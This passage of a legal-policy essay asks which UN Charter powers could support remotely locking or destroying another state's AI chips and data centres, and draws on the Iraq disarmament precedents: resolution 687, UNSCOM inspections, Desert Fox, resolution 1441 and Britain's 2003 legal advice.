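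The comparison is imperfect, because a state that loses control of its nuclear weapons may be unable to defend itself, whereas State A would lose the ability to train a model. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg also accept that economic pressure alone is not force. They adapt Schmitt's list of factors that states are likely to consider when classifying an operation, including how severe and immediate its effects are, how deeply it intrudes into the target's systems and whether it looks military. A lock's effects would be immediate and easy to measure. But if a company applied the lock through its normal licensing system, it would intrude little and would not look military.

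The design of the lock could therefore affect which Chapter VII power applies. If the chips regularly need new licences to keep running, withholding them resembles an embargo. If the chips run until they receive a command to stop, sending that command is closer to a cyber operation, and State A could more easily describe it as an attack.

De Souza Dias is sceptical of such distinctions. She argues that the line between virtual and physical spaces is "imaginary and often unhelpful", and that the Council's military measures could be based on software, hardware or data. If so, a lock operated by a military cyber command might be a military measure even if it broke nothing. She also lists emergency shutdown systems among the technical responses to cyber incidents. These are safeguards that governments and companies have adopted against malicious cyber operations, so her list only weakly supports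 shutting down another state's computers against its will. She does not say which articles of the Charter her measures would fall under.

On balance, a lock that works by withholding licences fits best under Article 41, because it causes no damage and a civilian company can apply it without entering State A's systems. A destructive cyber operation fits best under Article 42.

The Council could avoid the dispute by saying only that it is acting under Chapter VII, as it often does, without naming an article. Permission to use "all necessary means" would cover every method from a lock to an air strike. The distinction matters when some members want to rule out force. In 2006 the Council cited Article 41 when it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran, in large part because China and Russia did not want anyone to treat the sanctions as permission for an attack. If it cited Article 41 for State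 A, the designer's home state could have the licences withheld, but a state that wrecked the hardware would probably exceed its mandate.

### Orders and authorisations

The verb in a paragraph of a Council resolution shows whether the paragraph is an order, an authorisation or a request. According to Graham, "decides" and "authorizes" normally introduce the operative decisions, while "urges" and "calls upon" introduce requests. For example, in Resolution 1973 on Libya, adopted in March 2011, the Council decided to ban flights in Libyan airspace and authorised states to take all necessary measures to enforce the ban.

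A resolution on State A could likewise give orders to State A and the chip designer's home state, and authorise willing states to disable the data centre.

The order to the home state would rest on Article 25, which makes the Council's decisions binding, and Article 48, which lets the Council decide whether all members or only some must carry them out. The Council could therefore impose the duty on a single government. This suits AI chips because only a few countries have companies that design them, and the designer may be the only one able to withhold a licence.

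The home state would then have to make the company comply. Schmitt and the other experts expect the same problem with internet providers, and suggest that states may need new laws or regulations. The United States already has such a law, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, which allows the president to restrict economic relations and communications with a foreign country when the Council has decided on such measures under Article 41. If the designer were American, treating the remote lock as an Article 41 measure might give the president an additional power to instruct the company, although American export controls could achieve much of the same result.

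The Council might also try to order the company directly. De Souza Dias suggests that it could address technology companies, as it has addressed armed groups and individuals, but she acknowledges that only some lawyers think such orders bind anyone other than states. Article 25 mentions only UN members, so an order to the company's home state would be legally much safer.

Other governments would also have a duty under Article 2(5) of the United Nations Charter not to assist a state against which the UN is taking enforcement action. A government that rented State A replacement computing power would probably break this rule, even if the resolution did not mention cloud services. Article 50 allows countries to consult the Council about a solution if the measures cause them special economic problems, for example because their businesses relied on State A's data centres, but it does not entitle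 them to compensation.

An authorisation is weaker because it depends on volunteers. The Council might authorise an air strike that nobody is willing to carry out, or one that only State A's rivals volunteer for.

### Domestic jurisdiction and conflicting treaties

If State A argued that its data centres were a domestic matter, the Council could rely on the exemption for enforcement measures in Article 2(7). An embargo or an authorised strike clearly falls within the exemption, but a request for a pause under Article 40 might not, because the Council would not yet be enforcing anything. The Council could also argue that a matter it has found to threaten international peace is no longer essentially domestic.

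State A might also rely on a treaty, such as a trade agreement in which the designer's home state promised not to restrict exports of chips and software to State A. Under Article 103, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under any other international agreement. The home state would therefore have to obey the Council despite the trade agreement.

The leading example began when a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya argued that the Montreal Convention, a 1971 treaty on crimes against civil aviation, entitled it to try the men itself. In March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice for interim orders to stop both countries from putting pressure on it. Three days after the hearings ended,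 the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions.

On 14 April 1992 the International Court of Justice rejected Libya's requests in orders published as *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992). The vote in the case against the United States was 11 to 5. The judges reasoned that Article 25 of the UN Charter required all the parties to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and that under Article 103 this duty prevailed over any other agreement, including the Montreal Convention.

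The Lockerbie orders are good authority for applying a Council decision despite a trade agreement, but they are not a final ruling. The Court was considering only interim measures, and it found a duty to obey resolution 748 on a first view of the case. In 1998 the Court decided that it could hear the full case, but the parties dropped it in 2003 before the Court ruled on the merits.

Article 103 also refers only to treaties, so customary rules, such as the rule against intervention, would still protect State A. Graham finds it unclear whether Article 103 overrides custom, but thinks the Council's decisions must be able to override it in practice, because otherwise any authorisation to use force on another state's territory would violate that state's sovereignty. The Council probably cannot set aside certain fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide.

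Article 103 may also not cover authorisations, because it gives priority to "obligations" and a state that the Council has merely authorised to act is not obliged to do so. British courts faced this question after British forces in Iraq held Hilal Al-Jedda for three years without charge, relying on a Council resolution that authorised detention. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Article 103 covered authorisations as well as orders. Four years later the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in the same case. It found that the resolution had not obliged Britain to detain him, so it did not conflict with his right to liberty and Article 103 did not apply.

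If the Council merely authorised the designer's home state to withhold licences, State A could similarly argue that the home state had been free to keep its promises under the trade agreement and had chosen to break them. An order to withhold them would remove that choice and give the home state a much stronger defence.

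## How did the Council have Iraq's weapons programmes destroyed?

In April 1991, five weeks after an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Council gave Iraq a binding order to disarm. No international inspectors had previously been authorised to destroy a country's chemical, biological and missile programmes, according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN body that replaced UNSCOM in 1999.

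Twelve members voted for *Resolution 687 (1991)* on 3 April. Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. The Council said it was acting under Chapter VII but did not name an article.

The resolution also provided that the formal ceasefire would begin only when Iraq notified the UN that it accepted the terms. Iraq did so on 6 April, while coalition troops were still on its territory. It complained in its letter, which the United Nations published, that the resolution was unjust and an attack on the sovereignty of states. The speaker of its parliament said there was "no other choice than to accept it", according to the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, April 6, 1991*. The Council's president nevertheless recorded the acceptance as "irrevocable and without qualifying conditions" in a letter reproduced by the United Nations.

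### The terms of section C

Section C of UN Security Council resolution 687 (paragraphs 7 to 14) contains the disarmament terms. In paragraph 7, the Council only "invites" Iraq to reaffirm the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war and to ratify the 1972 treaty against possessing biological weapons.

Paragraph 8 orders Iraq to "unconditionally accept the destruction, removal, or rendering harmless, under international supervision" of two groups of items. The first is all chemical and biological weapons, with their components and every facility for researching, developing or making them. The second is all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, with their major parts and the plants that repair or produce them. Iraq could keep its shorter-range missiles and its conventional forces.

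The words "rendering harmless" gave the inspectors some latitude with equipment that had other uses. For example, Iraq had built missile launchers on six heavy trailers. Once UNSCOM had verified that the launching gear was destroyed, it let Iraq keep the trailers for permitted work, according to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999), an account of its disarmament work.

Paragraph 9 sets out the procedure. Iraq had 15 days to declare the location, amount and type of everything covered by paragraph 8. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to draw up a plan and form a Special Commission, UNSCOM, which would inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. Iraq had to hand its chemical and biological items over to UNSCOM and destroy its missiles itself while inspectors watched. The Council expected this to take another 45 days.

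Under paragraph 10, Iraq also had to promise never to use, develop, build or acquire such weapons again. The Council asked for a plan to monitor Iraq's compliance and set no end date for the monitoring.

Paragraphs 11 to 13 of the 1991 resolution gave the IAEA responsibility for nuclear weapons. The agency had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years, whereas no international body inspected on site for chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. Iraq had to place all material usable in a nuclear weapon under the IAEA's exclusive control. UNSCOM supported the agency's inspections, and only UNSCOM could designate undeclared sites for the agency to visit. Despite the IAEA's assurances at the time of the Osirak raid, its inspectors had conclusive evidence within months of the resolution that Iraq had been developing a nuclear bomb.

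Paragraph 14 describes Iraq's disarmament as a step towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The paragraph imposed no duties on Iraq, but lawyers later cited it in arguments about how long Iraq's duties would last.

The Council used sanctions to enforce these terms. It had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990. Under paragraph 22, the ban on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, would end only when the Council had approved a scheme to compensate the victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed everything in paragraphs 8 to 13. Since ending the ban required the Council's agreement, any permanent member could keep it in place with a veto. A separate ban on selling arms and weapons technology to Iraq would last until the Council decided otherwise.

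### What the later resolutions added

The 45-day timetable soon proved unrealistic. In resolution 699, adopted on 17 June 1991, the Council approved the plans for destruction and confirmed that UNSCOM and the IAEA had authority to continue until they finished. It also made Iraq liable for the full cost. The money was supposed to come from Iraqi oil sales, but Iraq did not agree to sell oil on the UN's terms until mid-1996. Until then UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and contributions from governments, and the IAEA had to postpone an inspection in late 1991 for lack of funds.

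Iraq began obstructing the inspectors almost immediately. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, between 23 and 28 June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to stop inspectors from intercepting vehicles carrying calutrons (machines for enriching uranium). The inspectors later seized the equipment and had it destroyed.

The Council responded on 15 August with resolution 707, which found Iraq in "material breach" of resolution 687. That phrase became important in later arguments about the use of force. The Council demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of the weapons programmes, immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle the inspectors wanted to see, and permission for them to fly over the whole country. It also ended Iraq's legal ownership of the nuclear items it had to give up.

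Resolution 715, adopted on 11 October 1991, approved the plans for long-term monitoring and extended inspections to civilian industry. Marauhn (1992), in *The Implementation of Disarmament and Arms Control Obligations Imposed upon Iraq*, describes how this worked for chemicals that have both military and civilian uses. Iraq could use the chemicals on one list if it regularly reported on them and on the plants that handled them. It needed UNSCOM's prior agreement to have any of the more dangerous chemicals on a second list. The nuclear plan was stricter and allowed Iraq only a few peaceful uses of imported isotopes, each of which needed the IAEA's approval. Iraq called the plans unlawful and did not accept them until late 1993.

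The Council made its last addition in resolution 1051, adopted on 27 March 1996, when inspectors had been working in Iraq for almost five years. The resolution created a system for tracking dual-use goods imported into Iraq. All fifteen members voted for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003). Iraq and its suppliers' governments had to notify a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit of these deliveries, and inspectors checked the goods at the border and again where Iraq was using them.

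### How the inspectors worked

An agreement that took effect on 14 May 1991 allowed UNSCOM's inspectors to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, copy documents, interview officials, take samples out of the country and photograph sites from the air. They usually didn't tell their Iraqi escorts which site they were visiting until they got there.

UNSCOM was small for its task. Its headquarters had about a dozen specialists in the first months and just over 60 staff in 1998, when its Baghdad centre had up to 100. Governments lent most of the experts and paid their salaries. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes hard to show that these experts answered only to UNSCOM, and says that fear of foreign spying may have been one reason Iraq hid things. UNSCOM also sent samples to national laboratories without giving Iraq a share, and Iraq disputed several results. UNMOVIC later gave Iraq part of each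 sample and had at least two laboratories test the rest.

Iraq declared what it had, UNSCOM checked the declaration, and then the items were destroyed, removed or made harmless under supervision. Iraq had the duty to disclose, so UNSCOM did not have to prove that something was missing before asking about it.

Because Iraq's declarations were incomplete, UNSCOM needed other sources. Governments flew surveillance aircraft over Iraq for it, and two of them shared satellite images, which helped reveal that Iraq was moving missile parts and destroying equipment it had not declared. Inspectors flew over sites in helicopters and left cameras running in factories. They also found some of their best evidence in ordinary office items. In 1992 a team visiting a construction company found a wall chart of its completed projects, including nuclear, chemical, biological and missile facilities. In 1995 another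 team found the telephone directory of the agency in charge of military industry, which helped UNSCOM work out who reported to whom.

The biggest breakthrough came after Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel, who had run that agency, defected in August 1995. Fearing what he would reveal, Iraq led the inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm. Less than two months earlier, UNSCOM had reported that the essential elements of Iraq's banned missile and chemical capabilities were gone, and that the remaining gaps did not suggest concealment, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. After reading the documents, UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years. It withdrew earlier findings for which it had taken Iraq's declarations at face value, and began to insist on documents and physical evidence.

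### What UNSCOM destroyed and what it could account for

Most of the chemical weapons were destroyed at Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons site, where UNSCOM supervised the building of an incinerator for mustard agent and a plant to neutralise nerve agents. Some weapons were too unstable to move, so in early 1992 the first destruction team destroyed 463 rockets where they were stored. The destruction of Iraq's declared stockpile ended in June 1994 and involved about 100 experts from 23 countries, according to *Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed*.

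By March 1998, UNSCOM (1998) had supervised the destruction of 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent, more than 3,000 tonnes of ingredients and 426 pieces of production equipment. Coalition bombing in 1991 had destroyed about 5,500 filled chemical munitions, according to UN News' *UN releases report on Iraq's chemical weapons programme*. UNSCOM's total includes empty munitions, so the two are not quite comparable, but the inspectors clearly got rid of far more than the bombing did. The difference was greater still for missiles, because the bombing destroyed none of Iraq's operational Al Hussein missiles, a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud, or their mobile launchers. Factories had also moved most of their missile-making equipment to safety before the attacks.

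UNSCOM checked Iraq's claims about its missiles by trying to establish what had happened to each of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. It knew the number because the foreign supplier had provided delivery records and engine serial numbers.

| What happened to the missiles | Number | UNSCOM's main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
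| Fired in the Iran–Iraq war | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Used in tests and development, 1985–1990 | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf war | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all confirmed by other sources |
| Destroyed under supervision, July 1991 | 48 | Inspectors' own observation |
| Destroyed secretly by Iraq, July and October 1991 | 85 | Iraqi documents and excavated engine parts |

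The 85 missiles in the last row caused the most trouble. In 1991 Iraq declared only 48 operational missiles and hid these 85, almost two thirds of its force. It admitted this in March 1992 but said it had since destroyed the hidden missiles itself. Doing so in secret broke resolution 687, which required international supervision, and left UNSCOM with no reliable record of what Iraq had destroyed. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of the 85 missiles. UNSCOM therefore considered 817 of the 819 imported missiles accounted for. It still could not account for about 50 warheads, more than 500 tonnes of fuel and seven missiles that Iraq said it had made itself.

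Iraq had also destroyed chemical weapons and records in secret. It first said that its work on VX, a highly lethal nerve agent, had never gone beyond laboratory research, but in 1996 it admitted to producing 3.9 tonnes. In 1997, six years into the inspections, UNSCOM found another 325 pieces of chemical production equipment that Iraq had kept.

Even so, the disarmament largely worked. A UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons has been eliminated", Inter Press Service reported. UNMOVIC later judged that the monitoring had also deterred Iraq from restarting its programmes, though this was partly a UN body assessing its own work. But the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical weapons.

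All this depended on Iraq letting the inspectors in, and on the Council backing them when Iraq refused. Iraq barred teams from several sites in June 1996 and again in 1997. The Council at first condemned these refusals unanimously, but in October 1997 China, France, Russia, Egypt and Kenya abstained on a resolution threatening travel restrictions on Iraqi officials. Cooperation broke down in 1998.

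### Al Hakam

The inspectors' hardest task was to recognise a weapons plant that looked like a civilian one. Al Hakam was a group of about twenty large buildings spread across the desert south-west of Baghdad. Iraq built it in the late 1980s to produce biological weapons, and used it to make botulinum toxin from 1989 and anthrax from 1990. The coalition did not know what the site was and never bombed it, but did bomb a baby milk factory that it suspected of making biological weapons.

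In April 1991 Iraq told the UN that it had no biological weapons programme. The next month it declared Al Hakam as a civilian plant for making vaccines or single-cell protein, a foodstuff grown from microbes. Before the inspectors arrived, Iraqi staff removed documents, decontaminated buildings, rearranged equipment and prepared cover stories.

Inspectors first visited in September 1991 and were suspicious because the site had air defences and bunker-like buildings, and was oddly remote for a business with such weak commercial prospects. But one national laboratory tested their samples and found no trace of biological weapons. The inspectors also assumed nobody would make dangerous germs in a plant with such poor safety barriers. Iraq later explained it had accepted the risk to its workers. UNSCOM inspected parts of the site once in 1992 and once in 1993, and regular monitoring did not begin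 until 1994.

Iraq's imports finally exposed its biological weapons programme. UNSCOM compared how much growth media (the nutrients in which bacteria multiply) Iraq had bought with how much it could show it had used for legitimate purposes, and Iraq could not explain the difference. On 1 July 1995, before Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents at Al Hakam. After he defected, it also admitted putting them into bombs and missile warheads.

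UNSCOM had the plant destroyed in May and June 1996, nearly five years after the first inspection. Iraqi workers demolished it while a team of 20 people from seven countries watched, according to the United Nations (1996). The workers blew up every building, then damaged several hundred pieces of equipment and set them in concrete so that nobody could repair them. UNSCOM handed back some furniture, air conditioners, chillers and other dual-use equipment, and planned to tag the most important items and monitor how Iraq used them. It left the roads intact so that inspectors could return.

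UNSCOM took less drastic action at Al Dawrah, a vaccine plant that a foreign company had built to protect cattle from foot-and-mouth disease. Iraq had taken it over in 1990 to make botulinum toxin. Inspectors visited repeatedly from 1991 and recognised that the plant could make biological agents, but they judged it legitimate because nobody had altered its original design. They learned of the weapons work only when Iraq admitted it in August 1995. UNSCOM then had the equipment used for the weapons programme destroyed and the air-handling system permanently disabled, but it did not demolish the plant.

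These two cases are the nearest parallel in Iraq to a civilian data centre, because the same machines could serve civilian or military purposes. UNMOVIC similarly concluded that all biological production equipment is dual-use and that nothing about it points unambiguously to weapons. At Al Hakam, inspectors could not tell what Iraq had used the equipment for just by seeing it.

### The dispute over the legal basis

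The Council had enforced Iraq's existing legal duties and also created a new one. Iraq's nuclear programme broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Marauhn notes that Iraq had no previous obligation to destroy some of its other arsenals. He adds that even its threats to use chemical weapons did not create one. The International Court of Justice had held in 1986 that a state need not limit its armaments unless it has agreed to. Lawyers therefore asked which part of the Charter allowed the Council to order a country to disarm.

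Article 39's requirement was easier to meet. Although Iraq had left Kuwait, the Council evidently still considered it a threat and repeatedly linked Iraq's weapons to the invasion. Marauhn accepts this and cites the German lawyer Jochen Frowein's view that the Council may find particular armaments to be a threat to the peace.

The choice of measure was more contentious. Compulsory disarmament is neither on Article 41's list of sanctions nor military action under Article 42, so on a strict reading the Council had exceeded its powers. Marauhn rejects that reading because he finds no evidence that the Charter's drafters intended it. He relies on a 1962 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which presumed that UN action is within the organisation's powers if it is appropriate for one of its stated purposes. The American lawyer Oscar Schachter went further. He thought Chapter VII left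 room for "almost any action" reasonably related to keeping the peace in the Gulf.

Neither argument identifies a specific article. Article 41 looks like the best fit, since the measures it lists are only examples and UNSCOM's inspectors used no armed force. But Article 41 is mainly about measures the Council can ask other states to take against a target, whereas resolution 687 required Iraq itself to give up weapons. Article 42 would explain the military pressure behind that demand, but not the inspections.

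Marauhn says Iraq's obligations under resolution 687 were "mandatory measures" and not treaty obligations. The alternative is that the duty came from Iraq's consent, which would make the resolution something like a peace treaty. The wording supports Marauhn, because the Council decided that Iraq "shall" accept the destruction of its weapons and did not offer it terms to negotiate. But the Council also made the ceasefire depend on Iraq's acceptance, so it is unclear from this case whether an order alone would have been enough, which matters for any later mandate against a state that has not just lost a war.

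Even lawyers who thought the resolution valid saw limits to it. Marauhn argues that the measures had to be proportionate, and that the Council could not have taken away all of Iraq's weapons without regard for its legitimate security. Here he follows Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg's 1991 analysis of the resolution. Marauhn also thinks it significant that the Council always heard Iraq's side before condemning it, although the Charter does not expressly require this.

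The permanent ban and the monitoring were the hardest parts to justify, because they went well beyond the emergency of 1991. Marauhn suggests that the Council therefore presented them in paragraph 14 as a step towards a regional ban. Heintschel von Heinegg concluded that if the Council failed to create a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, Iraq might eventually no longer be bound by section C. No such zone was created, but the Council kept Iraq's disarmament obligations in force until December 2010.

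## What did the Iraq mandate allow once Iraq stopped cooperating?

Resolution 687 required Iraq to disarm, but the Council did not say what other states could do if Iraq refused. The United States and Britain attacked Iraq in January 1993, December 1998 and March 2003, each time claiming the Council had already authorised it. Lawyers call this implied authorisation, the contested claim that an earlier resolution permits force without a new vote when the target breaks its terms. France took part in the 1993 attack and Russia backed it, but by early 1998 both agreed with China that the Council had given no such authorisation.

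### The argument and the reply

The argument starts with resolution 678, in which the Security Council authorised force against Iraq in November 1990. The Council allowed force to get Iraq out of Kuwait, uphold "all subsequent relevant resolutions" and restore peace and security in the area, and it set no end date. Supporters say the conditional ceasefire in resolution 687 only suspended this permission, because the Council reaffirmed resolution 678 in the same resolution. They argue that a material breach by Iraq, meaning a violation serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire, would revive the permission.

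In August 1992 the UN's chief lawyer, Carl-August Fleischhauer, advised the Secretary-General that the permission to use force could revive if the Security Council agreed that Iraq had violated its obligations and considered the violation serious enough to end the ceasefire. He said a statement by the Council's president would be enough, but individual governments could not decide for themselves. His advice, which did not bind any state, appears in *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot.

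Britain agreed with Fleischhauer. The United States thought a breach was a matter of objective fact, which any state could assess. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, wrote in March 2003 that he knew of no other state that shared the American view, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

Opponents reply that only the Council could end the ceasefire. In paragraph 34 of resolution 687, the Council decided to keep the matter before it, or "remain seized" of it, and to take any "further steps" needed to implement the resolution. On this reading, the Council kept for itself the decision on how to respond to a breach. Supporters can answer that the Council did not withdraw its earlier permission when it reserved the power to do more.

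But the Council never said that the permission was only suspended, as the barristers Rabinder Singh and Charlotte Kilroy pointed out in an opinion reported in MEED's *Prominent UK lawyers dispute legality of war on Iraq*. It could easily have done so. Resolution 686, passed a month before resolution 687, had expressly kept the permission to use force in place while Iraq met a first set of demands.

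Some lawyers saw an advantage in ambiguity, because it let a government such as China's tolerate an operation it could not vote for. The American lawyer Anthony D'Amato thought it unrealistic to insist on unambiguous authorisation, and even read resolution 487 as covert support for Israel's raid on Osirak. Lobel and Ratner (1999) disagree in *By passing the Security Council*, arguing that a permanent member that abstains has chosen to let a resolution pass, whereas silence from the Council shows no such choice. They would also read broad aims narrowly, so that "restoring international peace and security" in resolution 678 covered only expelling Iraq from Kuwait.

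The opponents of implied authorisation have the stronger argument on the text. The best support for implied authorisation is how governments reacted when it was first used.

### January 1993

In early January 1993 Iraq refused to let UN aircraft fly inspectors into the country, and its personnel entered the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border. The Council's president issued statements on 8 and 11 January that called Iraq's conduct a material breach and warned of "serious consequences". China and Russia agreed to both statements. American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraq on 13 January, and more strikes followed on 17 and 18 January.

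The day after the first raid, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali told journalists in Paris that the raid had a mandate from the Council and complied with the Charter (United Nations, *Transcript of Press Conference by Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali*, 1993). The British minister Douglas Hogg similarly told Parliament that Iraq's breaches and the Council's warnings entitled the coalition to take "necessary and proportionate action" to make Iraq comply (Hansard, 1993). However, he justified attacks on Iraqi missile systems in the no-fly zones, where allied aircraft were patrolling, as self-defence, so not all the raids relied on implied authorisation.

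Support for the raids weakened within a week. Russia had backed them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Concerned Over Iraq Strikes*. But on 18 January it asked Washington not to carry out any more without the Council's approval, the Los Angeles Times (1993) reported. France complained that an American raid had gone beyond the UN resolutions. By then, senior UN officials were privately calling the legal justification "tenuous", according to Doyle's *Confrontation with Iraq* (1993).

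The episode is a good precedent for a limited strike in response to a breach the whole Council has just condemned, but a poor one for a longer campaign, because even France and Russia objected when the bombing continued.

### Operation Desert Fox

In early 1998, after inspections had begun to break down, the United States threatened a large attack unless Iraq gave inspectors unconditional access. Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad and negotiated an agreement on access to eight presidential sites. The Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 1154, warning that any violation would have the "severest consequences". On 31 October Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM altogether. Five days later the Council, again unanimously, condemned this in resolution 1205 as a "flagrant violation" of resolution 687.

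On 14 November, with American and British forces about to attack, Iraq promised full cooperation. A month later UNSCOM's head, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported that Iraq had not kept its word. Iraq replied that he was complaining about five incidents in 300 inspections. The IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated well enough for the agency to do its work.

Butler withdrew his inspectors, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes, known as Operation Desert Fox. Council members were still discussing Butler's report when they learned of the attack. The UN Security Council's *3955th Meeting* (1998) records that night's debate. Britain's ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, said that resolution 1205 had "implicitly revived" the permission in resolution 678, and the American representative, Peter Burleigh, said the coalition was exercising the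 authority given by resolution 678. The record shows that few members accepted this legal argument. Japan was the only other member to support the strikes.

Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, rejected "outright" the attempt to rely on an old mandate. He pointed out that the Council had decided in resolution 1205 to remain seized of the matter. China condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. France was more cautious. It deplored the events that had led to the strikes, regretted Iraq's failure to cooperate fully, and did not address the legal argument.

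Four elected members, Brazil, Costa Rica, Kenya and Sweden, were just as firm that the decision belonged to the Council. Kenya reminded the others that it had voted for resolution 1205 on the understanding that nothing in it could "open the door" to action without the Council's clear authority. Sweden blamed Iraq for the crisis and said it might have voted for military action as a last resort, but no one had asked the Council to vote on it.

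Resolution 1205 met Fleischhauer's first condition, because the Council had found a violation. It is doubtful that the resolution met the second. The Council had not stated that the ceasefire was over, and at least one member had voted for the resolution because it believed the text authorised nothing.

### The end of UNSCOM

Iraq did not let UNSCOM back in. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. Since the mid-1990s UNSCOM had been intercepting Iraqi radio traffic to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons, using equipment and experts from several governments. The same signals could reveal where Iraq's military units were and how its leaders protected themselves. In March the Washington Post, citing American officials and documents, reported that American agents had also hidden their own listening equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring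 system without telling UNSCOM.

Butler denied that he had allowed anyone to misuse the inspections. But Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave it evidence. They also made it harder for other governments to defend an inspectorate whose experts were mostly on loan from national governments. Days after Desert Fox, Russia and France had already called for a new method of inspection, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep the existing one, according to RFE/RL (1998).

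The Council took a year to agree on a replacement. Resolution 1284, adopted on 17 December 1999, created UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. The resolution also made it easier for Iraq to get relief from sanctions, because the Council would suspend them if the inspectors reported that Iraq was cooperating on key tasks, rather than wait for complete disarmament. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained, according to the Congressional Research Service.

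Iraq rejected the offer. British intelligence judged in November 2000 that Iraq felt little pressure to negotiate, because its income from oil smuggling had risen and more countries were trading with it. Desert Fox had destroyed some military targets, but it had also ended the inspections it was supposed to enforce, and inspectors did not return until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

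### Resolution 1441 and the invasion

In September 2002 President George W. Bush challenged the UN to enforce its resolutions on Iraq. Four days later, Iraq agreed to let inspectors return. The Council then negotiated for eight weeks over a new resolution. According to MEED, France, Russia and China rejected a first draft that would have authorised states to use "all necessary means" after a breach.

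All fifteen members voted for the final text, resolution 1441, on 8 November. The Council found that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" but gave it "a final opportunity" to comply. False statements in Iraq's weapons declaration, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach and would be reported to the Council "for assessment". The Council would then meet to consider the situation. The Council also recalled that it had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

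The executive summary of the Iraq Inquiry (2016) calls the text a compromise with deliberate ambiguities. The members left open how serious a failure would have to be, who would decide that it had happened, and whether the Council had to pass a second resolution before anyone could use force. Greenstock described the American position and the French and Russian position as "irreconcilable".

China, France and Russia then issued a joint statement that the resolution "excludes any automaticity in the use of force". The American ambassador, John Negroponte, also told the Council that the resolution contained no automaticity, but added that it did not stop any state from acting to enforce UN resolutions if the Council failed to do so.

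In February 2003, Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a second resolution finding that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. France, Germany and Russia responded that the conditions for using force had not been met and that inspections should continue. The sponsors could not get a majority, let alone avoid a veto, and they abandoned the draft. The invasion began on 20 March.

### The legal advice in London

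Britain's legal advice shows how heavily its government had to rely on the ambiguous wording of resolution 1441. Three days after the vote, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told the prime minister's office that he was "not at all optimistic" about the legal case for war without a second resolution. When the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, later summarised resolution 1441 as telling Iraq to "comply or else", Goldsmith replied that the question was who would decide the "or else". In mid-January 2003 he gave Prime Minister Tony Blair draft advice that resolution 1441 did not authorise force by itself.

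Goldsmith then spoke to Greenstock and to American government lawyers about the negotiations. The Americans insisted that they would never have accepted a text that required a second resolution. This was weak evidence, because the talks had taken place in private. Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, had warned that a court would probably not accept British telegrams about the talks, because the telegrams were neither independent nor agreed records.

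In formal advice on 7 March, Goldsmith wrote that a second resolution was the safest course, but that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one. He argued that the Council, in resolution 1441, had already found Iraq in material breach and had only suspended the consequences to give it a final opportunity to comply. If Iraq failed to comply, the authorisation to use force in resolution 678 would revive without another Council decision. The main difficulty with this argument is that resolution 1441 also provided for an assessment and a Council meeting if Iraq failed to comply, which would have served little purpose if the Council had already decided everything that mattered.

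Goldsmith admitted he could not be confident that a court would agree with him. He also wrote that Britain would need "hard evidence" that Iraq had failed to cooperate, and that the inspectors' views would be highly significant.

The head of the armed forces and the government's senior solicitor wanted a clear answer. On 13 March Goldsmith told his officials that the "better view" was that an invasion would be lawful. In his public statement of 17 March, quoted in Scoop's *Legal basis for use of force against Iraq*, he derived the authority to use force from the "combined effect" of resolutions 678, 687 and 1441. The cabinet saw this statement but not the doubts he had set out ten days earlier.

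The legal case now depended on whether Iraq had committed a further breach. Britain had always held that the Council should judge this, but Blair made the judgement himself. His office confirmed his "unequivocal view" that it had in a short letter on 15 March, and the Iraq Inquiry could not establish what evidence he had relied on. The Inquiry concluded that the way Britain arrived at a legal basis was "far from satisfactory", and that Britain had undermined the Council's authority while claiming to uphold it.

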